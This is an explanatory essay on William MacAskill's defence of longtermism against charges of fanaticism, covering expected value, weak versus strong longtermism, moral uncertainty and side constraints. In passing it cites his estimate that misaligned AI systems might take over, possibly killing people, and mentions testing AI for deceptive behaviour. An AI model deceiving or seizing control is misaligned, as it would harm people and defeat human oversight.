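# William MacAskill's defence of longtermism against the charge of fanaticism

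## What is the charge of fanaticism, and what was MacAskill defending?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known defender is the moral philosopher William MacAskill. According to Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, he taught at Oxford before joining Forethought, a research organisation, as a senior research fellow. He co-founded effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and wrote an introduction to it, *Doing Good Better*. He also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true.

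MacAskill made the case for longtermism to a general audience in August 2022, in the book *What We Owe the Future* and in a New York Times essay adapted from it, *The Case for Longtermism*. The book became a best-seller. In her hostile essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary lists some of the attention the book received: a New Yorker profile, the cover of Time, an appearance on The Daily Show and an endorsement from Elon Musk.

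Many critics found longtermism fanatical, but they meant different things by this. Some objected that it would have people chase tiny chances of vast benefits, others that it would sacrifice people alive today for people who do not yet exist, and others that it could excuse serious wrongs. All of these objections start from features of MacAskill's argument that he states openly, so the argument needs explaining first.

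### The three premises

The argument for longtermism is that future people matter morally, that there may be a huge number of them, and that what we do now can improve their lives.

MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail and doesn't clean up the pieces. A child later cuts herself on the glass. Whether this happens next week or next century seems to make no moral difference. The premise does not require people to care about everyone equally. MacAskill holds that they may care more about their contemporaries, much as parents care more about their own children, provided they do not ignore everyone else.

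The second premise is about how many people could live in the future. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation that spread to other stars might last for hundreds of trillions. In an interview published the same month by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said he did not know which of these futures would happen. He gave some probability to each, as well as to extinction within the coming centuries. His low estimate was that about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive today.

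He did not show the calculation, but the essay's assumptions produce a figure of about that size. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has 700,000 years left. If the world population also falls to a tenth of its present level, or 800 million, that makes 560 trillion years of human life. At 80 years each, that is seven trillion people, or nearly 900 for each of the eight billion now living. If the population stayed at its present level, the ratio would be ten times higher. On the longer timescales, the ratio reaches millions, billions or even trillions to one.

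MacAskill took longest to accept the third premise, that people today can affect the distant future. When the philosopher Toby Ord suggested to him in 2009 that existential risks (threats that could drastically reduce humanity's long-term potential) might matter more than global poverty, he thought the idea was "crackpot", and he didn't make such issues his main focus until about 2017. By 2022 he saw two ways to affect the distant future. One is to prevent human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the other is to improve the values that guide whatever society survives. His examples were screening wastewater around the world for new viruses, developing ultraviolet lamps that sterilise the air in a room, and testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

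### Why the numbers matter so much

To see how a large future can change what one ought to do now, it helps to have the idea of expected value. The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes:

expected value = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

Life expectancy works the same way. In MacAskill's example, a 10% chance of living 100 more years adds ten years to your life expectancy, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. You will actually get either 100 extra years or none, but the figure of ten lets you rank this gamble against others.

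Suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on malaria prevention, which would save 10,000 lives for certain, or on a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so malaria prevention is better. But on MacAskill's low estimate, eight trillion future people are also at stake. Counting them adds eight million expected lives, which makes the programme about 800 times better than malaria prevention.

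This sum assumes that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist, which many philosophers dispute. MacAskill accepts the assumption, but he told 80,000 Hours that the case for longtermism does not depend on it. Some actions affect how well future people live rather than how many there are. If we could reduce the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, that would matter to people who were going to exist anyway, and there could still be trillions of them.

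### Consequentialism and its rivals

Ranking gambles by expected value does not settle whether morality requires only that we produce the most value, and much of the charge of fanaticism depends on that question.

Under consequentialist moral theories, an act is right if it produces the best outcome, while under non-consequentialist theories, other things, such as rights and personal prerogatives, also determine what is right. Suppose the only way to save two people is to kill a third, who is innocent and does not consent. If nothing else is at stake, two deaths are worse than one, so a consequentialist concludes that you ought to kill. Most non-consequentialists think this would be seriously wrong because the third person has a right to life. They accept a side constraint, which is a moral limit on what you may do to others that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome.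 Bans on stealing and lying are other common examples. A side constraint need not be absolute, and MacAskill allows that killing one person might be justified if a billion lives were at stake, though not if ten were.

Consequentialists and non-consequentialists also disagree about what people may keep for themselves. If your money would do more good if someone else had it, a consequentialist thinks you should give it to them. Many non-consequentialists think you may spend at least some of it on your own life, even though the world would be slightly better if you did not.

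MacAskill's three premises do not mention consequentialism, and someone who believes in rights can accept all of them. Critics tend to suspect that the argument depends on consequentialism anyway, or at least that people who absorb it will start to reason like consequentialists.

### Three complaints

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, put the objection to MacAskill. If trillions upon trillions of people might exist, Wiblin suggested, longtermism seems to recommend changing your career, giving away all your money or breaking the law, just for a negligible influence on how their lives go. He added that the estimates behind such a decision might be little better than guesses. MacAskill replied that this combined several objections, and he addressed them separately.

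Decision theorists use "fanaticism" as a technical term for ranking a minute probability of an enormous benefit above a modest benefit that is certain, whenever the enormous benefit is large enough. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a gamble with a one in 10⁸⁴ chance of success (MacAskill said "trillion" seven times in a row). If the prize is more than 10⁸⁴ times as good as saving a life, the gamble has the higher expected value. Anyone who simply maximises expected value must then take it, even though it will almost certainly fail and the person will die. Longtermism attracts the charge of fanaticism because a future containing trillions of people, or trillions of trillions, might offer a prize that large.

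The objection that longtermism would sacrifice the present applies even when the probabilities are high. Suppose a policy would certainly impoverish everyone now alive and certainly make life a little better for everyone who comes after. With 1,000 future people for each present person, the total gain exceeds the total loss if each future person gains more than a thousandth of what each present person loses. Counting a future person's interests at a tenth of a present person's raises that threshold only to a hundredth, which gives present people little protection. With a million future people for each present person, the threshold is a hundred-thousandth even after that discount. MacAskill anticipates this objection in his essay, where he asks whether longtermism means sacrificing the present "on the altar of posterity".

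If nearly all value lies in the future, perhaps contributing to that future could justify almost any crime. The philosopher Peter Singer raised this worry in a column that Common Dreams (2021) republished a year before MacAskill's book. He was discussing the idea that humanity is living at the "hinge of history", a brief period that will decide whether our descendants fill the galaxy. Singer wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis found theirs in the promise of a thousand-year Reich.

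Singer was worried about what other people might do with the hinge-of-history idea. He did not accuse any living defender of the idea of being willing to condone atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name either. This concern differs from the claim that longtermism, correctly understood, implies that atrocities are sometimes right, and someone could reject that claim and still worry about how the idea might be used.

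The complaints are largely independent of one another. Someone who refuses on principle to bet on minute probabilities may still think that the present generation should impoverish itself for a guaranteed benefit to future generations, and someone who would never kill or lie for the greater good may still spend a career on a one in 10⁸⁴ chance. Side constraints mainly address the complaint about atrocities, and personal prerogatives mainly address the complaint about sacrifice. Neither does much to solve the problem of minute probabilities, which belongs to the theory of rational choice and arises independently of longtermism.

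### How the charge reached the public

Few magazine readers saw the objections sorted in this way. A good example of what they read instead is The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book by the journalist Alexander Zaitchik. The Independent Media Institute, where Zaitchik was a writing fellow, published an extract on 24 October 2022 under the title *Billionaires' Big Plans for Humanity's Long-Term Future*. A few weeks later, the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, which gave critics much more material.

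Zaitchik's review defines longtermism as the view that our highest duty is to increase, "however slightly", the chance that humanity survives long-term and colonises a supercluster of galaxies. Zaitchik argues that, because resources are limited, this duty requires sacrifices in the present. MacAskill's essay takes a much weaker position, calling the long-term future *a* key priority and not mentioning superclusters. The review does, however, make all three complaints.

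Zaitchik takes his example of reasoning from minute probabilities from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who developed the concept of existential risk. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, even if there is only a 1% chance that the future is as large as he supposes. Zaitchik gives the size of that future as "quadrillions" of people, which cannot be right. One per cent of a quadrillion is ten trillion, and multiplying this by Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk gives about a ten-millionth of one life. Bostrom's conclusion requires a future of at least 10⁴² people. Correcting the figure makes his reasoning no less alarming, and arguably more so. A larger problem for the charge is that the reasoning is Bostrom's, and MacAskill has since argued against Bostrom's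 rule that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus, in *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026).

The review has better evidence on sacrifice, though again most of it comes from MacAskill's colleagues and allies. In a 2013 dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more of the innovation the future depends on. Hilary Greaves, who has written with MacAskill, acknowledged that longtermist reasoning counts against some things that once looked ethically advisable, such as transferring resources from the affluent West to the global poor. Both statements are careful and qualified, but they might reasonably have startled a reader who knew MacAskill for raising money for malaria nets.

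Zaitchik's review also gives an example from outside philosophy. A friend of his was working with Indigenous groups in Ecuador, who were blocking roads to protest new oil and mining projects, and two protesters had died. Zaitchik calls this struggle a real-world manifestation of the book's thesis. Oil is an odd example, because MacAskill's essay recommends moving off carbon for the sake of both present and future people. Mining fits better, because Zaitchik argues that any economic growth, even if solar-powered, will need far more metal than anyone can dig up without wrecking the places it comes from. This disagreement, like the review's long passages on climate change, is mostly about geology and economics, and it would remain even if every philosophical complaint about fanaticism were answered.

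The review relies on Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist whom Singer had also cited, for the complaint about atrocities. Torres describes longtermism as an "immensely dangerous ideology" and compares it to apocalyptic religion. In Zaitchik's summary, longtermists are building a foundation for rationalising things far worse than indifference to the poor. The review names no such act that a longtermist had committed or defended, so the complaint was a prediction at this stage.

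The book itself sounds much milder than these quotations. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill, defends the view that the long-term future is the most important priority of all, but the book moves this stronger claim to an appendix. Zaitchik's explanation was that MacAskill had said openly on effective altruist forums that the strong version should be played down for marketing reasons, which left the weaker one to serve as a "gateway drug".

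## Does longtermism demand extreme sacrifice or bets on minute chances?

MacAskill answers the complaint about sacrifice partly by defending a weaker claim than his critics attribute to him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguished weak longtermism, on which the long-term future is one key moral priority among others, from strong longtermism, on which it is the most important one. When he says "longtermism" alone, he usually means the weak view.

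MacAskill gave two reasons for defending only the weak view in public. He feels very confident of it but much less confident that the long-term future comes first, and the difference doesn't matter in practice yet. Society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on making the long term go well (he admitted to picking this number "out of the air"), and he would be very happy if that rose to 1%. Someone who thinks the right figure is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both support that increase.

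MacAskill nonetheless told Spencer Greenberg the following month that strong longtermism is more likely true than not, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022). He had moral doubts, since the argument still has a consequentialist flavour and perhaps ethics is really about acting virtuously or being just to the people one has ties with. He also had empirical doubts. If there is a 0.1% risk of extinction every year and nobody can remove it, we should expect civilisation to last about a thousand years rather than millions.

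MacAskill also thinks that helping people now rarely conflicts with helping future generations. In his New York Times essay, he describes a "remarkable overlap" between the best ways to do each. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year, so moving away from those fuels helps both groups. He thinks the same is true of preventing pandemics, controlling AI and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

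Many policies help both groups, but we still have to decide what to put first. A charity that buys germ-killing lamps can't spend the same money on malaria nets, even if the lamps also stop people catching flu. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it would be "extremely suspicious and surprising" if the best thing for the very long term were also the best thing for the short term. Given his own estimates of the risks, he didn't think reducing them would be the very best thing to do if only the next century mattered. The essay is therefore too optimistic when it refers to the *best* ways to help each group.

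### Is there a limit to what longtermism can ask?

When Wiblin asked whether the present generation should impoverish itself for future generations, MacAskill said the question would never arise. He expected the best targeted projects to run out long before society spent most of its income on them, though he did not know whether this would happen at 50% of society's resources, 10% or even 1%. After that, he thought, the best way to help the future would be to build a generally flourishing society, which people alive today want anyway.

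He conceded, though, that he knows of no principle that sets a limit between giving nothing and giving everything. The same difficulty comes up in Peter Singer's work on global poverty. If a donation costs you less than it benefits someone else, it seems you should make it, and the same goes for the next one, until you are nearly as poor as the people you are helping.

MacAskill pointed out that letting people count their own interests for more, say three times as much as a stranger's, barely reduces the sacrifice required. The world's poorest people live on about $700 a year, and your money might do them 100 times as much good as it does you. You would have to keep giving until that ratio fell to three, which on a simple model happens when your income is about three times theirs, or $2,100.

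Discounting future people's interests runs into a similar problem. At a constant discount rate of 2% a year, someone living 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as someone living today. If the population stayed the same for ever, everyone who will ever live would together count for only about as much as 50 years' worth of people without a discount. MacAskill thinks this is clearly too little. But at a much lower rate, the future becomes overwhelming again. With a rate of one in a million per year, everyone who will ever live would count for about as much as a million years' worth of people. A rate that falls over time isn't a stable compromise either, because the sacrifice required then depends on how many future people there are. Wiblin imagined someone who thinks the Milky Way is the only galaxy and feels entitled to a good life, then learns that there are other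 galaxies and has to give everything away.

Wiblin also suggested a fixed budget, such as a third of one's resources for the impartial good and the rest for oneself and other commitments. MacAskill objected that a fixed budget stays the same however much is at stake. Suppose the present generation already spends a third of its GDP on the future, and then learns that the future will become a "dystopian hellscape" unless it spends one per cent more. Surely it should spend the extra. One could make an exception for emergencies, but MacAskill thought it hard to argue that we aren't in one now. He was sympathetic to the idea that, in pure moral philosophy, we should do as much good as we can.

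MacAskill is surely right that society as a whole won't come near that point. This is less reassuring for an individual who accepts the argument and wants to know how much to give. If anything, society's neglect makes the demand on that person greater, because the best projects still lack money and each donation does more good. He advises individuals to choose a level of giving that they can sustain and that others could copy. This is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't tell them where their duty ends.

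In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive view, on which the far future would still take priority even if much more had already been invested in it. The standard arguments are about what extra money can do now, when so few people spend anything on the problem. Someone could accept them and still deny that they justify spending half the world's income. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

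### Does the weak claim lead to the strong one?

In *The Long Long Long Run*, a review of MacAskill's book, Reich and Manuali ask what we should make of a philosopher who compromises the logic of an argument to make it palatable. Their suspicion that MacAskill does this is easier to assess once we know the argument for strong longtermism.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from the same ideas as the book, then compare the future and present benefits of spending money. Their example of a present benefit is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. One of their examples of a future benefit is AI safety, where they think it reasonable to assign a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion of careful spending would avert an existential catastrophe.

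The smallest future in their table of scenarios contains 100 trillion people. A one in 100,000 chance of saving that future is worth a billion lives, which comes to 100 lives for every $100, or 4,000 times as many as the nets save. But if MacAskill's worry about a permanent 0.1% annual risk is correct, there may be only about 100 billion people to come, and the advantage falls from 4,000 times to four times. Since the one in 100,000 is itself a rough judgement, an advantage that small could easily disappear. This is a good reason for more confidence in weak longtermism than in strong longtermism, even though the same premises support both.

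People do not automatically have a duty to bring about the better outcome, so Greaves and MacAskill give a further argument addressed to non-consequentialists. They think people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal costs are comparatively minor and no serious side constraint applies. They compare this to wartime, when people may lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or live with their families. They argue that choosing a career or a charity meets all these conditions for most people in rich countries.

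Some non-consequentialists would reply that tiny benefits to each of a vast number of people don't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with cases such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to vote. Each person's choice makes almost no difference to any other individual, yet at least some of these people have a duty to act. But they admit in a footnote that nobody in these examples has to pass up the chance to save many identified people. Someone who funds AI safety instead of malaria treatment might have to. They don't say how much we must give in total, only that society is nowhere near the cap, if there is one.

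This paper is the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, so MacAskill did not abandon it after taking a more modest position in public.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks the book's own reasoning has drastic implications. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (Boston Review, August 2022), he compares saving a million lives now with reducing the risk of extinction by 0.0001%, or one in a million. On MacAskill's low estimate of the future population, reducing the risk saves more lives in expectation, so it seems we should let the million die. Someone who accepts only weak longtermism can reject this conclusion, but they need a reason, and calling the future one priority among several doesn't provide one.

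Michael Plant, a wellbeing researcher, has nearly the opposite worry. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) objects that the book never defines "key priority" and that its three premises don't establish one. His counterexample is that philosophers matter, there could be many of them and we can make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping them is a key moral priority. MacAskill could fairly reply that philosophers don't outnumber everyone else a thousand to one. But once he relies on the size of the future and multiplies it by what we can do, he comes close to the strong claim.

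Plant also doubts that weak longtermism would change much. The book promises a "moral revolution", but its priorities include preventing pandemics and wars and making AI safe, which people already have reason to care about. MacAskill largely agrees that they do, and told Clearer Thinking that the world should do far more about these risks even if nobody cared about their children or grandchildren. Still, present-day concern has not raised spending from 0.1% to 1%. Weak longtermism could make a real difference by helping to bring about that tenfold increase, without recommending anything exotic.

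The journalist Kelsey Piper, who shares most of MacAskill's worldview, argues in her review for the magazine Asterisk that the disagreement is about whether anyone can predictably help future people. When she asks people who work on clean water or cash transfers why they don't work on the long-term future, they usually raise this doubt and almost never say that future people don't matter. If she is right, neither version of longtermism will persuade them without better evidence about what works.

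### Minute chances in theory

MacAskill concedes that minute chances pose a philosophical problem but denies that it arises in practice. He told 80,000 Hours that taking the one in 10⁸⁴ gamble seems wrong, but that every decision theory that rejects it has other very counterintuitive implications. He told Clearer Thinking that he would not be promoting longtermism if it depended on a "one in a billion billion" chance of saving 10⁶⁰ people. Anyone who accepted that reasoning should also take seriously even smaller chances of infinite value, and perhaps set up seminaries to work out how best to produce heaven on earth.

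Rejecting fanaticism also has hard-to-accept implications, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue. They start with a gamble that saves a thousand lives for certain, then repeatedly cut the chance of winning by 1% of its current value while making the prize a thousand times larger. Each change looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance is one in a trillion. Anyone who doesn't prefer the last gamble to the first must either deny that "better than" is transitive or accept that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance. The second option leads to extreme risk aversion in other cases. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that people who reject fanaticism may also have to let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect. He concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible option.

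### How small are the chances in practice?

The risks MacAskill estimated in 2022 were far greater than one in a trillion. He put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics this century at about 0.5%, and the chance that misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals conflict with ours) take over at about 3%. He thought such a takeover was as likely as not to involve killing people. He told Clearer Thinking that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was something like 10%, and that he was particularly worried about people misusing it. Piper notes that most longtermists put the risk of AI takeover substantially higher than his 3%.

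All these figures predate ChatGPT and were rough even then. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a war between great powers in our lifetimes was about 40%, then told Clearer Thinking it was 20%, or maybe one in three. But even if an estimate is ten times too high, the true probability can still be more than minute. MacAskill recalled a powerful person telling him that even a 5% chance of catastrophe was "fanatical", and he wondered whether that person took out insurance.

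MacAskill's favourite comparison is with seat belts. He wears one even on a one-mile drive, when his chance of dying is about one in 300 million. This shows that we don't ignore small probabilities when the precaution takes little effort. If you have 50 years left to live, a one in 300 million chance of death shortens your life by about five seconds in expectation. If the belt removes a third of the risk, it saves you a little under two seconds, roughly the time it takes to fasten, so the precaution is about worth it.

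Devoting a career to a long shot is a much larger sacrifice than wearing a seat belt, so the comparison alone can't justify it. A longtermist would reply that the benefit is also much larger, with trillions of lives at stake instead of one. But this reply again relies on the size of the benefit to make up for a small chance, and a person who distrusts that reasoning won't be reassured by the fact that people wear seat belts. Greaves and MacAskill themselves wonder whether such calculations are why people wear them on short journeys.

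### One person's share

The chance of a catastrophe is also different from the chance that you will prevent it. MacAskill responds by considering groups. If a protest movement has a thousand members and a 10% chance of changing policy, each member's average share of that chance is 1 in 10,000. He thinks it would be very odd to say that the movement should act but that every member is wrong to take part.

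But someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much they would raise the movement's chance of success, which could be far less than the average share. If one more member raises the chance from 10% to 10.001%, that person contributes 1 in 100,000. If someone equally good would otherwise have taken their place, they may contribute close to nothing. A founder might contribute more than the average. MacAskill accepted this in Clearer Thinking, where he called equal shares a first approximation and said he was really concerned with each person's marginal contribution.

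Greenberg pressed MacAskill on what probability an ordinary effective altruist should put on preventing a third world war. MacAskill guessed that a committed group could cut that risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If a group of a thousand could also cut his 0.5% estimate of extinction risk from a pandemic by a tenth, it would have a one in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, and the average member's share would be one in two million. For comparison, Wiblin put the chance that a single vote swings an election at about one in a million in a smallish country and one in ten million in the biggest ones, and many people think voting is worthwhile.

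Small donors are much less likely to make a difference. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and that a philanthropist gives $10,000 with a proportional effect. They put this donor's chance of making the difference at one in ten billion, but $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion, so the chance is one in 100 billion. Even at their figure, they doubt that we could find ordinary decisions that depend on such a small probability and don't seem fanatical. They therefore allow that the chances may be "problematically small" for individuals though not for society, and they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. MacAskill was less cautious with 80,000 Hours.

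They still lean towards trusting our intuitions about society, because people reason badly about very small probabilities. The group argument also has some force. If eight billion people each had an independent one in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, their combined chance would be about 8%. If they each took a one in 10⁸⁴ gamble instead, their combined chance would be about one in 10⁷⁴, which is still negligible. A donation to a large project can therefore contribute to a combined chance worth taking seriously, unlike the gambles in the philosophical examples.

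Whether the project itself is likely enough to work is a separate question. Piper says she knows MacAskill doesn't believe in chasing one-in-a-billion chances, but she finds doing so an obvious consequence of the book's focus. The book dwells on the size of the future and shows that people have sometimes changed history, but it doesn't estimate how often they succeed. Plant makes a similar point about the book's main historical example, the abolition of slavery. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which he considers generous, that is far from influencing the world a million years from now. Preventing extinction avoids this difficulty better than changing values does, because extinction is permanent.

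Greenberg still worried about how the probabilities were estimated. We have data on how often seat belts save lives, but someone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of stopping a world war is guessing. Greenberg would rather take a well-founded one-in-a-hundred chance of doing something smaller. MacAskill said that choosing the more robust option was "not insane at all", provided one still judged it by its effects on the whole future. But he added that if everyone avoided guesswork, nobody would work on policy for new technologies in their early stages.

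## Can moral uncertainty and side constraints stop the end from justifying the means?

Someone who believes they have a reasonable chance of improving a vast future still has to decide what they may do to other people in trying to improve it. MacAskill argues that we shouldn't do wrong for the sake of the future, because we should be unsure which moral theory is true and because wrongs done for a greater good usually backfire.

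MacAskill rejected the idea that "the ends always justify the means" and endorsed "moral side-constraints (don't violate people's rights!)" in a tweet on 16 August 2022, the day *What We Owe the Future* came out (quoted in Bramble 2023, *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*). In the book, he also argues that we should respect constraints against harming others and that people who calculate that some harmful act is for the best are nearly always mistaken. He pointed back to these passages after FTX collapsed.

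### Hedging between moral theories

MacAskill doesn't call himself a utilitarian, though he says utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to argue for in seminars. It is the consequentialist theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), that we should have some degree of belief in several moral views and "take a compromise between them". Cowen thought this was just pluralism, the view that there are many independent sources of moral reasons. MacAskill agreed that the two look very similar in practice, but he thinks the moral truth might be quite simple and isn't sure what it is. On this argument, we should respect rights because utilitarianism might be wrong, so someone who became certain of utilitarianism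 would no longer have this reason to respect them.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) make the case for hedging against moral error, arguing against simply following the theory you find most likely. Suppose Sophie is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a non-consequentialist theory, and could kill one person to save ten. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and splits her 60% evenly between them. Non-consequentialism is now the most likely theory by her lights, so by the same rule she shouldn't kill, even though she has learned nothing relevant to the killing.

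Sophie could instead ask which option is most likely to be permissible, but that ignores how serious a mistake would be. Suppose someone leans 51% to 49% towards the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and she could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. Going ahead seems reckless, because it would be terrible if her favoured view is wrong, while refusing would be only a small mistake if that view is right.

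MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore recommend choosing the act with the greatest expected choiceworthiness, which is how strongly each moral theory favours the act, weighted by one's credence in that theory and summed. The sum has the same form as expected value, with theories in place of outcomes:

expected choiceworthiness = (credence in theory 1 × score on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × score on theory 2) + …

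MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the resulting compromise is roughly "one each" for consequentialism and non-consequentialism. It favours giving money away, because consequentialists object to keeping money that would do more good elsewhere and neither side objects to giving it. It also respects rights, because non-consequentialists see killing one person to save two as a wrong that MacAskill thinks is serious enough to weigh heavily with anyone who gives their view real credence.

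This compromise helps with the complaint about atrocities but makes the complaint about sacrifice worse. It is also less even than "one each" suggests. If only consequentialists object to keeping the money, even a 1% credence in consequentialism is enough to favour giving (unless you owe the money to your family, say). In the killing case each side objects to a different choice, so the answer depends on how strongly they object. When Wiblin raised this problem, MacAskill said that the exact trade-off was "much more complicated" but that the argument at least pointed in a particular direction.

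### How much can a constraint withstand?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose your credence is 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in non-consequentialism, and you could kill one person to save N others. Doing nothing scores zero on both theories. The killing scores N − 1 on consequentialism, which is the net number of lives saved, and −10 on non-consequentialism, however many people it saves.

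| People saved (N) | Consequentialism: 0.6 × (N − 1) | Non-consequentialism: 0.4 × (−10) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −4 | −3.4 |
| 7 | 3.6 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | −4 | 0.2 |
| 8 million | about 4.8 million | −4 | about 4.8 million |

Someone who is morally uncertain still shouldn't kill one person to save two, even if they think consequentialism is more likely to be true. They should kill one if it saves eight or more.

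The last row matters for longtermism because, on MacAskill's low estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected eight million future lives. To rule out the killing in that case, the penalty would have to be about 12 million instead of 10. With a penalty of 10, you would have to be about 99.9999% sure that consequentialism is false. Even a one in a trillion reduction in the risk would be worth eight lives and so justify the killing, though MacAskill would refuse to act on a chance that small.

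He would also choose a much larger penalty. He allows that saving a billion lives might justify a killing, so suppose the penalty is a billion lives. A one in a million reduction in extinction risk would then not outweigh the constraint, but a reduction of about one in 12,000 would. If there are a million future people for each person alive today, instead of a thousand, a reduction of about one in 12 million would be enough. Any finite penalty can be outweighed if the future population is assumed to be large enough.

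Cowen found a similar weakness with a different example. He asked whether MacAskill would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world, including its future, and a 49% chance of destroying it all. MacAskill said he would need considerably better odds because he puts weight on several moral views. Cowen then raised the odds to 90% to 10%, but with the bet played 200 times. The chance of surviving all 200 rounds is about one in 1.4 billion, yet each round looks like a much better bet than the one MacAskill had turned down. MacAskill conceded that Cowen could always offer better odds.

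### Infinite penalties

Making the penalty infinite, so that no number of lives could outweigh it, would suit an absolutist, someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. But it would lead to fanaticism of the opposite kind, in which a minute credence in a strict prohibition outweighs any number of lives. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying has a choiceworthiness of minus infinity on that theory, then its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and it would be even if Doug's credence were one in a billion. He would have to let ten people die because of a theory he is almost certain is false.

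Doug can't reach that conclusion, because he should also give some credence to a theory on which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the ten people. Both options then have infinitely bad scores. If he also gives some credence to theories on which each option is infinitely right, the sums are undefined and he can't rank any option above any other.

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised this problem, suggested either accepting the strange conclusion or giving such theories zero or infinitely small credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. They think absolutism is false, but on some readings Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe believed it, and it would be overconfident to rule it out completely. If God announced that absolutism was true, that would surely count as evidence for it.

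Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when we are unsure about facts, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They know of no wholly satisfactory way to handle such possibilities, but they expect that whatever works there will work for moral theories too. This fairly answers the complaint that their method has a special flaw, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how firmly to hold a side constraint. MacAskill can say that the real probabilities involved in extinction aren't minute, but plenty of reasonable people do have a small credence in absolutism.

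They also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking of acts, with no measure of how much worse lying is than letting people die. They would then combine the theories with the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence. In Doug's case the vote favours lying by 99 to 1, which seems right. But if both theories are treated this way in the earlier example, killing wins by 60 to 40 even when it saves only two people, and with the credences reversed it would lose even if it saved a billion. Limiting each theory's influence stops small credences from dominating, but only by ignoring the stakes, which were the reason for hedging.

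### Finding a common scale

The remaining possibility is to compare the theories more carefully. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that moral theories share a common scale, so we can ask whether killing matters more on a non-consequentialist theory than saving a million lives does on a utilitarian one. For any theory, there is another that differs only in having scores, say, a million times larger. They count these as different theories and think we should divide our credence between them using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, as we do elsewhere in ethics.

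Suppose the penalty is 10 again, but you move one percentage point of your credence to a version of non-consequentialism on which the penalty is a billion. That alone subtracts 10 million from the score for killing, enough to outweigh the 4.8 million in the last row of the table. But you could just as easily give another percentage point to a version of consequentialism with all its scores multiplied by a million, and killing would score higher again. The common scale makes the question meaningful, but the answer still depends on small credences in extreme versions of each theory.

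The same freedom gives Doug another way out. Instead of assuming that he and the absolutist agree about the value of saving a life, he can assume that they agree about how bad it is to lie. For a utilitarian, ten lives matter far more than a lie, so on this second comparison saving them carries the same infinite kind of weight as the absolutist's prohibition. Doug's co-inventors find the first comparison more plausible but think he should give some credence to both. They calculate that he should lie as long as his credence in the second kind of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. (Their original description of the case implies one in 999, which makes lying easier still.)

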